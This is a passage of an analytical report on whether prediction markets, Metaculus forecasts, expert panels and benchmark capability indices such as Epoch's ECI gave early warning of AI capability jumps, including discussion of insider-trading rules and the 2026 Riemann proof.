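But they would have learned only that a browser was about to be released. Year in Search ranks what people looked up, and a bet on GPT-5.2's release date doesn't indicate how good the model is. Someone who had only read rumours could also have made that bet. None of these cases involves leaderboard rankings, although anyone who knows how an unreleased model has performed has an obvious incentive to trade Kalshi's weekly contracts on Arena's top model.

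The contracts themselves are part of the problem. One on the release of Google's Gemini 3.0 drew 3,568 traders and $6 million in volume, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data. Its rules required the model to be open to the general public and to either carry the name Gemini 3.0 or be a recognized successor to Gemini 2.0. A closed test did not count, however powerful the model. Polymarket also offered a series of contracts on whether a Claude Mythos model would be released by various deadlines. Five of them, with deadlines from 9 June to 31 July 2026, drew about $4 million. Anthropic had published the preview's test scores long before then, so those prices could not have warned of the jump.

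### From strikes to AI models

As with a military strike, a small group sets the date of an AI release and has reasons to keep it secret. If prices move similarly before both, the median of 32% on the day before a strike is a better guide than the 97% for talks. But more people can see the preparations for a release. Customers, for instance, were testing Claude Mythos Preview well before its announcement. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective also points out that a government can call off a strike at the last minute, so even an insider has reason to wait before betting. A model's test results don't change once its developer has them, so an employee could bet on them weeks ahead. Prices might therefore give more warning of an AI advance than of a strike, if a suitable contract existed.

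Everyone expects a company's next model to come eventually, so π is close to 100%. An observer then only needs to learn about G, the part that prices are least informative about, although prices were better at timing when an event already looked likely. It is uncertain whether a capability jump will happen at all, and a ladder for one would have to name the capability, for example by asking when any AI model will reach a given score on a difficult benchmark.

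Such a ladder would also help interpret a sudden shift. Suppose the end-of-January contract is at 10% and the end-of-December contract is at 60%, so G for January is 0.17. If the January price jumps to 25% while December stays at 60%, G rises to 0.42, meaning traders now expect the advance sooner. If January rises to 15% and December to 90%, G is still 0.17, and traders are more confident that the advance will happen but have not changed their view of when. A company deciding whether to patch its software this week should care more about the first shift, even though the second moves the December price by 30 points.

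### What the rules on insider trading change

American law treats most prediction-market contracts as commodity derivatives, overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the Commodity Exchange Act forbids trading on nonpublic information obtained through government service. The main tool against insider trading by company staff is the CFTC's general anti-fraud rule. Mitts and Ofir wrote in March 2026 that the agency had never applied that rule to prediction markets in a contested case. After Kalshi fined two of its traders in February 2026, the CFTC issued a notice saying it had "full authority to police" insider trading on such platforms, Front Office Sports reported.

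The Google case has since brought the question to court. Prosecutors charged the engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and the CFTC filed a civil complaint the same day, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026). By August the agency had brought charges in at least three cases.

The platforms differ in how closely they watch their users. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and even more in the first quarter of 2026. Among other checks, Kalshi compares traders' names with lists of campaign staff. By October it was examining even a handful of small bets on the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026). Polymarket's international site leaves traders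 anonymous, so an insider who wants to avoid detection has good reason to trade there. This could be one reason if a contract on an AI release jumps on Polymarket before it moves on Kalshi.

Stricter enforcement makes trading on inside information riskier, so prices should contain less of it. An alarm tuned on 2025 prices could then miss more events in later years, and a stable price would be weaker evidence that nothing is coming. Insiders who still trade have an incentive to bet smaller amounts, which makes them harder to detect. Mitts and Ofir's screen already excludes positions below $500.

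Enforcement might also attract more ordinary traders, who now have reason to fear losing to insiders. In most theories of trading, having more ordinary traders makes the remaining insiders' bets easier to hide but also more profitable. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective thinks enforcement is too slow and wants to ban the riskiest markets, including those on military action, which would end the signal from those markets. The Adam Smith Institute's *But, but, insider information is the very point of prediction markets* argues instead that these markets exist to get private information into prices.

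Trading on lawfully obtained information remains legal if it involves no deception, so an outsider who infers from job advertisements, server traffic or a leaked file name that a new model is close can bet on it openly. Such clues may come later than an employee's knowledge and be less reliable.

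## Forecasting platforms on AI: what their numbers did around past surprises

An outsider who infers from public clues that a stronger AI model is coming can also forecast it on Metaculus, without risking money. The site has had questions about AI for more than ten years, so its record covers several advances that surprised most people. If enough forecasters had expected them, the site's aggregate forecasts would have shifted before the news.

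AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the professional Fan Hui in October 2015, but DeepMind did not publish the result until January 2016. According to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the Metaculus forecast that a program would beat a professional was 30% before the news and 90% afterwards. It did not reach 100% because some users doubted that the match was official enough to count. The forecast was still 30% after AlphaGo had won, so if anyone who knew the result had entered a forecast, there were too few of them to move the number much.

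Published accounts rarely give forecast values for exact days. The table lists the available values and marks missing ones with a dash. Two rows concern November 2026, when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. P versus NP is the open problem of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

| Public news | Forecast | A week before | Last value before | Soon after |
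|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's win, January 2016 | A program beats a professional (Metaculus) | – | 30% | 90% |
| New AI papers, April 2022 | First general AI, easier question (Metaculus) | – | About 2042 | 2036 |
| Gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | – | – | – | – |
| Riemann proof, 20 November 2026 | Date of a solution (Metaculus) | 2035 | 2035 | Already solved |
| Riemann proof, 20 November 2026 | P versus NP solved before 2028 (Kalshi) | 5% | – | Over 50% |

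For the Olympiad, no platform series from that month is available, only forecasts from earlier years. Wherever there are forecasts from both before and after the news, the large move came after it.

In 2021, Metaculus had a question on whether its own odds of human-level AI by 2040 would triple within a month. A rise in probability from 60% to 81.8% would be enough. The odds on the Go question rose 21-fold after the news about Fan Hui, and those on P versus NP rose about 19-fold after the Riemann proof. A tripling rule would have raised an alarm both times, but only after the news was public.

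### Spring 2022: news, newcomers or attention

In two of the most popular questions on Metaculus, forecasters predict when someone will build the first general AI. The easier question requires a single system that can pass for a human in conversation, do well on a school mathematics exam, understand ambiguous sentences and play a difficult video game. For the harder one, the system must also answer questions on any subject at an expert level and assemble a Lego set. The median forecast for the easier question has swung widely.

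| Date | Median, easier question |
|---|---|
| When the question opened | 2055 |
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| November 2020 | 2032 |
| February 2021 | 2036 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| Before the fall of April 2022 | About 2042 |
| After it | 2036 |

The first large fall followed the release of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The median then rose by 15 years in 14 months. The passing of time explains only about 14 months of that rise, and Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, sees "approximately no reason" for the rest. In April 2022, the median fell by six years within days, but it was still four years later than in November 2020.

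News is the usual explanation for the April fall. In late March, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers could get better models from the same computing power by training smaller ones on more text. In early April, Google presented the language model PaLM, and OpenAI presented the image generator DALL-E 2. PaLM had little technical novelty, but it improved with scale about as much as earlier research had predicted. One forecaster whom Alexander quotes wrote that such results remove uncertainty even if they were predictable. This is a sound reason to update, because if there was a real chance that larger models would stop improving, ruling it out should bring the date forward. Commenters also cite Gato, a DeepMind model that could chat, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it came out in May, too late to explain the fall.

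Newcomers could also have caused the fall. About 60 people joined the question within a few days, an increase of about 20%, and over a month the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354. If Metaculus already used today's formula, which gives recent forecasts more weight, the newest 60 of the 354 forecasters carried 83% of the total weight. Newcomers with a median just before 2036 could have moved the overall median from 2042 to 2036 even if none of the other 294 people changed their forecasts. If 60 existing forecasters had renewed their forecasts in the same days, the newcomers would still have had about half the weight.

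Some existing users did change their minds, though not always because of the papers. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, returned to the question in April and May after almost two years without forecasting on it. He wrote that he had mostly rethought the question, and that such rethinking often happens around "splashy events" because people discuss the subject more then. In that case, the date of a shift shows when people paid attention, which can be long after the evidence appeared.

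The medians alone can't separate these explanations. An analyst with access to individual forecasts could recompute the median using only people who had forecast both before and after the fall. The limited evidence suggests that forecasters did change their minds, and that the mix of forecasters changed too. The median for the harder question also fell, from mid-2057 to October 2031 in the year to 2023, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. But many of the same people forecast on both questions, so the two falls are not independent. The harder question's median may have started falling in December 2021, before any of these papers, although the series is too noisy to identify the month.

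The April 2022 drop in forecasts is the best evidence that platforms can give early warning. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months later, and according to Alexander, neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 moved the forecast on the easier question much, so forecasters seem to have already expected something like them. But an official who had acted on every large shift would have acted in 2020 and then stood down in 2021. Extrapolating the shifts would have been worse, since a straight line through the harder question's medians pointed to general AI in October 2025, and a line through only the medians from 2022 onward pointed to October 31, 2023.

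### Later dates in 2025, earlier dates in 2026

According to *AGI Timelines* (2026), the median for the harder question was between 2032 and 2033 through most of 2025, which was later than in 2023. The newsletter puts it at 2031 in February 2026, but a copy of the site from early 2026 shows Metaculus at August 2032, with 1,800 forecasters. These two figures differ by about as much as the supposed shift, so the Metaculus numbers are weak evidence that the median shifted in early 2026.

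Individual forecasts provide clearer evidence than aggregates, because a change in who is forecasting can't affect them. Among well-known forecasters who had published predicted dates for general AI more than once, most moved their dates later during 2025. Everyone in that group who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier.

AI progress did not slow in 2025. METR, which tests AI models, measures each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer term. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index also rose, from about 145 in March to 155 in December.

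Forecast dates can move later even while progress speeds up, if people expected it to speed up more. Greenblatt had seen good arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. They didn't, which ruled out one of the fastest scenarios. An official who took the later dates to mean that progress was slowing would have been wrong.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes reasons with its forecasts, so readers can see what prompted each move in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the dates sharply earlier for a more advanced milestone,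 an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers.

| Update | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Kokotajlo's median for AI engineers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | New METR measurements and the strength of new models |
| 16 August | Dates slightly earlier | New methods, including revenue and the speed-up of coding work |
| 10 November | All contributors expect AI researchers in 2027; Kokotajlo had given 50% before 2029 | METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before |

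The large moves in April and November both followed measurements, and the November move came within days. Twelve weeks before METR's estimate, the same group had said its dates had hardly changed. Lifland and colleagues call the acceleration very unexpected.

### From the Mathematical Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked about this milestone in 2022, along with other milestones and risks, in a survey of 169 people that included subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had put the probability of AI reaching gold by 2025 at 2.3%,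 and experts had put it at 8.6%.

Those forecasts were three years old by then, and the result was a smaller jump from what models could do just before. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* notes that a public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved a medium-difficulty problem from the same contest when given four attempts, and came close on two easier ones.

Forecasts about research mathematics did worse. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and six were still open at the start of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP are two of them. A third, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, fell to an OpenAI model in September 2026. The table compares earlier forecasts on such problems. The first row comes from a question that Metaculus opened in October 2024. The others come from Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof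 of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* and Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*

| Forecast | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone solves a Millennium problem | December 2033 (January 2025) | June 2035 (November 2025) |
| OpenAI proves Riemann before 2027 | 5% (December 2025) | 3% (April 2026) |
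| AI solves one of 129 major conjectures before 2027 | 29% (April 2026) | 21% (June 2026) |
| Anyone proves Riemann by 2028 | 14% (October 2025) | 25% (February 2026) |

Three of the four forecasts moved the wrong way in the year before AI solved two Millennium problems, although the second was right that OpenAI would not be first with Riemann. Much of the movement in the Manifold prices reflects only the passing of time. If the chance per day had stayed constant from April to June, the 29% would have fallen to about 23% without any news. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) recounts that in mid-May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous 80-year-old problem in geometry. That should have made another such result seem more likely, though it did not settle the market, but the price fell as it would have without the news.

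The fourth forecast moved in the right direction nine months before the proof. One person could easily have moved the price that far, even though the change looks like a warning in hindsight. In October, only 20 people had traded in that market, for a total of 363 units of play money.

In August 2026, Anthropic published an unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis by its model Claude. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved open problems, including one on a weaker version of the hypothesis. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that, despite all the evidence the public had seen by November, the central Metaculus estimate was still 2035 only days before the proof. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

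The estimate had been moving in the right direction. It was still in the 2040s in July, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If it was 2045 then, the move to 2035 roughly doubled the implied daily probability. Someone following the question could have inferred that AI was getting better at mathematics, but they could also have learned this from the papers that caused the shift. Mowshowitz adds that many users don't renew their forecasts, so an up-to-date median would have been somewhat earlier than 2035, though still far from 2026.

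If the chance of a proof is the same every day, a median of mid-2035 implies a 0.15% chance in any given week. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, who had worked with Claude, announced the proof on Friday 20 November. According to his timeline, he and Claude finished a more general version on 16 November, so at least one person knew of the proof four days before the announcement. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer the next day, Saturday 21 November.

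Kalshi's contract on P versus NP then rose from 5% to more than 50% within a week. Mowshowitz calls the rise an overreaction, although 5% had been too low, and has no strong opinion on the new price. He considers the traders' 16% chance of a verified solution within 37 days too high, and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low. If someone does solve P versus NP in 2027, the rise will count as a warning with months of lead time, though anyone could have drawn the same warning from the Riemann proof.

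### What expert panels add

A panel that surveys the same people repeatedly avoids shifts in the aggregate forecast caused by changes in who is forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and about half from uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts. Which experts answer therefore matters a great deal, and keeping the panel fixed removes a large source of noise.

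Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's importance by 2040, first in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. On the scale they used, 8 means a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 means a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, the rise reflects a change of opinion and not a change in who was surveyed. The shift was small, with 74% staying within one point of their earlier answer. Another 11% lowered their rating by more than a point.

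The drawback is that these surveys are slow. The second one took three weeks and asked experts to forecast the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from the 1.5 hours AI had reached when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so more than four fifths of the expected increase had already happened.

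Several groups have compared forecasts with results. The first row below comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The rest come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which scored 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
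| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, 2026 | 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

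The 421 respondents forecast benchmark results well. Most had found the survey through a newsletter and posts about AI, and half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. The 2022 participants, who were less specialized, were much less accurate. For four AI milestones, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so they didn't underestimate progress in general.

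Later forecasts were often too low as well. Todd expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but the best score reached 94% by September (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked ten forecasts from January and found that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead.

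A benchmark result far above a panel's forecast is weak evidence of a capability jump, because the forecast may have been too low. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend, so it also helps to compare each new result with that trend. A reader of the LEAP report also raised a caveat about the programming result. The new model, GPT-5.2, solved five of the test's 15 problems. The best earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three.

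### Shifts that come from wording or imitation

A 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers shows how much a question's wording matters. The median answer was 2061 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, but 2138 for when they could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The answers were 77 years apart even though the two descriptions mean almost the same thing.

Platforms keep a question's wording fixed, so differences in wording should not cause shifts within one series, but they do cause false shifts when someone compares different series. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert expected general AI in 2050, while Metaculus's forecast was 2031 or 2032. LEAP's question requires a system that beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its experts predict when most panelists will agree that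 such a system exists, which could be after the system is built. This kind of question is easy to misread. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its first report on the panel after readers objected. The report had presented predictions about what other panelists would say as if they were probabilities of the events.

Resolution rules can also keep a forecast low after AI has met the question's criteria as most people understand them. Several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July 2026, yet an August copy of Polymarket's page for *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* showed "Yes" at 22%. That price may predate the contest, but the rules would justify a low price even afterward, because the contract relies on two prize organizers instead of the Olympiad results. The Metaculus question on Millennium problems requires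 publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which can take years. If a moderator relaxed either rule, the forecast could jump without any change in AI.

Habit also affects forecasts, but more slowly. When researchers repeated the 2016 survey in 2022, the typical predicted date for a milestone had moved three years later. People seem to forecast partly by distance, always placing a hard but possible task about six years away. In the 2022 survey, experts expected five of the milestones to take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT met them within three months. In a later survey, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether that change reflects new evidence or an old tendency to place general AI 15 to 25 years ahead.

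Imitation is the hardest of these effects to measure. In April 2022, some observers suspected that the newcomers were following many alarmed posts on a few online forums. If 60 people enter similar forecasts after reading the same three posts, the median moves as if all 60 had weighed the evidence themselves, even though only the three people who wrote the posts had done so. Metaculus hides the median on new questions for this reason, but the two general-AI questions had already been open for a long time, so anyone could see the current median before forecasting.

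### Whether AI forecasters shorten the delay

Much of the delay on Metaculus comes from people who don't update their forecasts. An AI system can redo all of its forecasts every day, and as long as its developer leaves it unchanged, its numbers can't shift because new forecasters have joined. Such a system usually combines a general model like ChatGPT or Claude with a program that guides it through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*).

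AI forecasting systems have quickly become accurate. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of the ten best systems with ten professional forecasters at Metaculus. A score of zero means equal performance, and a negative score means the humans did better. The AI team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.3 in spring 2026 and −0.3 that summer, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone. These live contests are better evidence than earlier tests on past questions, because systems in those tests could sometimes find the answers online. *AI forecasting in 2026* expresses doubt about several claims based on such tests.

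Accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee early warning. *Beyond Brier* (2026) analyzed 370,972 forecasts by language models on questions that also had an active market. Adding the model's forecast to the market price raised the probability assigned to the right answer by only about 0.1%. This suggests that AI systems add little to the price where many people already trade. They could help more on the many AI questions that attract few traders. But most of these systems use the same few models and read the same news, so ten of them shifting together would not be ten independent signals. A developer could also cause a shift without any news by replacing the underlying model.

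One AI forecast about the Riemann hypothesis was even further off than the Metaculus median. Mowshowitz shows an exchange in which someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The Metaculus median of 2035 implies about 0.9% for 40 days, again assuming a constant chance per day. Claude later said its largest error was not considering that a proof might already exist, even though the question itself was evidence of that.

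## Benchmark leaderboards and capability indices: how soon they show a jump

Most forecasts about AI moved only after news of an advance. Test scores can't give advance warning of a jump in a single model either, because the model must exist before anyone can test it. But a faster trend affects many successive models. If the first one or two are enough to show that progress has sped up, their scores can still warn people about later models.

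### One score from many tests

Any one benchmark is useful only for a while, because it can't show even large differences between models when they all score close to 0% or all score close to 100%. According to Epoch AI, scores tend to get close to 100% within one to three years, so a leaderboard for a single test can't show whether AI is improving faster than it was five years ago.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this with item response theory, a method from education for comparing students who sat different exams. The chance that a student answers a question correctly is

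P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the student's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the student has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. Epoch AI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark as a single question, so P becomes the model's expected score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different discrimination.

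| | WeirdML (*a* = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (*a* = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Gain in ability needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 points | About 13 points |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to its own level, but models also outgrow it sooner.

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce all the known scores. This works because different tests have some models in common. If models A and B both have scores on an old test, and B and C both have scores on a newer one, the formula can place A and C on one scale even though they share no test. The units are arbitrary; Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

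Epoch AI includes a model in its capability index only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on nearly every existing test would not qualify, so the index could miss the largest jumps until someone wrote harder tests.

New results also change the scores of old models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 140.5 in a list with data through December 2025 and 143.0 in the list of 1 September 2026, although the model had not changed. The difference equals about two months of progress at the recent rate. Testing whether the index would have given a warning therefore requires the scores that were public at the time.

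A more basic objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that nobody knows whether each additional point represents the same amount of improvement. This is a serious problem for comparing progress from 125 to 130 with progress from 155 to 160, but it matters less for detecting a sudden change of pace. Stretching the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a break by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

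### Two to three months in a simulation

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To test how soon the index would reveal an acceleration, they simulated a history of AI in which they knew when the acceleration occurred.

Ho and colleagues simulated 600 models released at random times between 2020 and 2030. The models' ability rose at a constant rate until the start of 2027 and at a multiple of that rate afterwards, while 30 benchmarks got harder at a constant rate throughout. Each model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, with some random error in its scores. Ho and colleagues then estimated the models' abilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for the best models. They counted the acceleration as detected if the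 line was steeper after the bend than before it by more than a set ratio.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Fourfold and eightfold accelerations were hardly any quicker to detect. Noise mattered far more, since raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

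The method also raised false alarms in simulated histories with a constant pace, 38% of the time on average and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If 20 of 100 periods contained a real acceleration and the method caught all 20, it would also give about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method only to flag possible accelerations for closer study, and suggest that sequential tests (the family that includes CUSUM) might be more reliable.

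Some of the simulation's assumptions make detection easier than it is in practice. It assumes that the pace changes on a single day, every model gets its scores on release, and all models are close to the best of their time. Real releases include many small, cheap models whose scores provide little information about the frontier. In Epoch AI's data for the four years to December 2025, only 17 models set a new record, or about one every three months. Two to three months of real data would therefore contain about one new record.

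### How long the 2024 acceleration took to find

When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real scores, they estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast after April 2024. Their threshold for an alarm was 2 times, so the detector would not have raised an alarm even with a year and a half of data after the change.

Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with the index and dated the bend to 8 April 2024, with growth rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% range for the date is March 2023 to August 2024, and the range for the ratio of the new growth rate to the old is 1.3 to 3.1. A line with a bend fitted better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how strictly the comparison penalized the bend.

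The first published hint came from a different measure, METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and reported that it might have started doubling every four months in 2024 instead of every seven. The table counts the delays from April 2024 and from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

| Publication | Date | Delay from April 2024 | Delay from September 2024 |
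|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, possible acceleration | March 2025 | 11 months | 6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, bend in combined scores | 2 December 2025 | 20 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, comparison of eight curves | 16 April 2026 | 24 months | 19 months |

These delays are several times longer than the two to three months in the simulation, partly because nobody was running the index in 2024. When Ho and colleagues announced their paper, they hoped that with enough data the index "could give us an early warning signal" in the future.

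Data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026 suggest that a running index could have raised an alarm three months after the first reasoning models appeared. The trend for models without reasoning was rising by about 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the two reasoning models released in September 2024, scored 136.6, which was four points above the trend but still inside the band that should contain 90% of new record-setting models. On 17 December 2024 the full o1 model scored 142.7, well above the band's upper limit of 139.2. The three-month estimate is optimistic because the band uses models released as late as February 2025 and some of the benchmarks did not exist yet in December 2024.

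The April date is also partly a product of the method. A bent line can't jump, so if reasoning models arrived with a sudden gain, the line has to start climbing faster before they exist. When reasoning and non-reasoning models are given separate lines, the reasoning line starts almost five points above the other in September 2024. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before anyone could use a reasoning model. The September count in the table is therefore probably fairer.

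### Which curve fits best

If progress is faster than before, it may have sped up once or may still be accelerating. Epoch AI compared eight types of curve in April 2026. The slowest was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. The other six were a bent line, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for other models), and four smooth curves.

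A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the early data and checked how well it predicted the next six months. Epoch AI then added one more observation and repeated the test. The tests covered four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

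The pair of separate lines did best overall on the first three measures. But several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't determine how fast progress will be in a few years. On WeirdML V2, the one measure that showed no acceleration, a single straight line did best. Developers may have neglected its restrictive conditions in training, but the simpler explanation is a lack of data. The results cover only about a year before reasoning models, which is too little to show a change reliably.

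The agreement among three of the four measures is weaker evidence than it sounds because the three overlap. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. All three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. A jump in skills that are harder to check might not appear in any of them. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that six models, including the top two on the index, had fallen short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees when tested on its own work tasks.

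The public index showed no sign of a second break by September 2026. Record-setting reasoning models had gained about 14 points a year, and all 13 were inside their 90% band. This is a weak test because the band comes from the same 13 models. Still, no model had beaten the June record by mid-August, when the trend was already two points above it.

### Claude Mythos Preview: one point above the line

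Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. The scores of Anthropic's best models had risen in a nearly straight line until Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The system card reports how much steeper the line becomes if the bend is placed at either of two earlier models.

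| Bend placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The two estimates are far apart because they divide nearly the same gain above the old trend by different lengths of time. Anthropic later put Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend line, which is about five months of progress. An extra 5.8 points adds about 16 points a year to the slope over the 134 days since Opus 4.5, and about 35 over the 61 days since Opus 4.6. Anthropic's own fits give increases of 13 and 52, so they also show a steeper new trend when the assumed bend is closer to the new model.

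A single high score could mean that the model was an exception, that AI capability had risen in a single step, or that progress had become permanently faster. The table shows how far above the old trend line Anthropic's next top models would be in each case, using the slower of the two new trends.

| Explanation | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |
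| One-off step | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Faster trend | 5.8 | 9.1 | 12.5 |

In April, all three rows are the same, so no statistical method can tell them apart. By July, the second and third differ by 3.3 points, but the public index's margin of error for a single top model is about three points either way. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take until autumn, or several new models. The steeper trend of 67.4 points a year would have been easier to check, because the gap would have grown by more than four points a month.

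Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Claude Mythos Preview and was only 1.0 point above the old line, within the usual error. This is weaker evidence than it seems that Mythos Preview was an exception. Leaked documents described Mythos Preview as part of a new class of models larger than Opus. If size caused the jump, a new Opus model should have stayed near the old line whatever happened to the largest models. Opus 4.7 also set no record, so a method that looks only at record-setting models would have ignored it.

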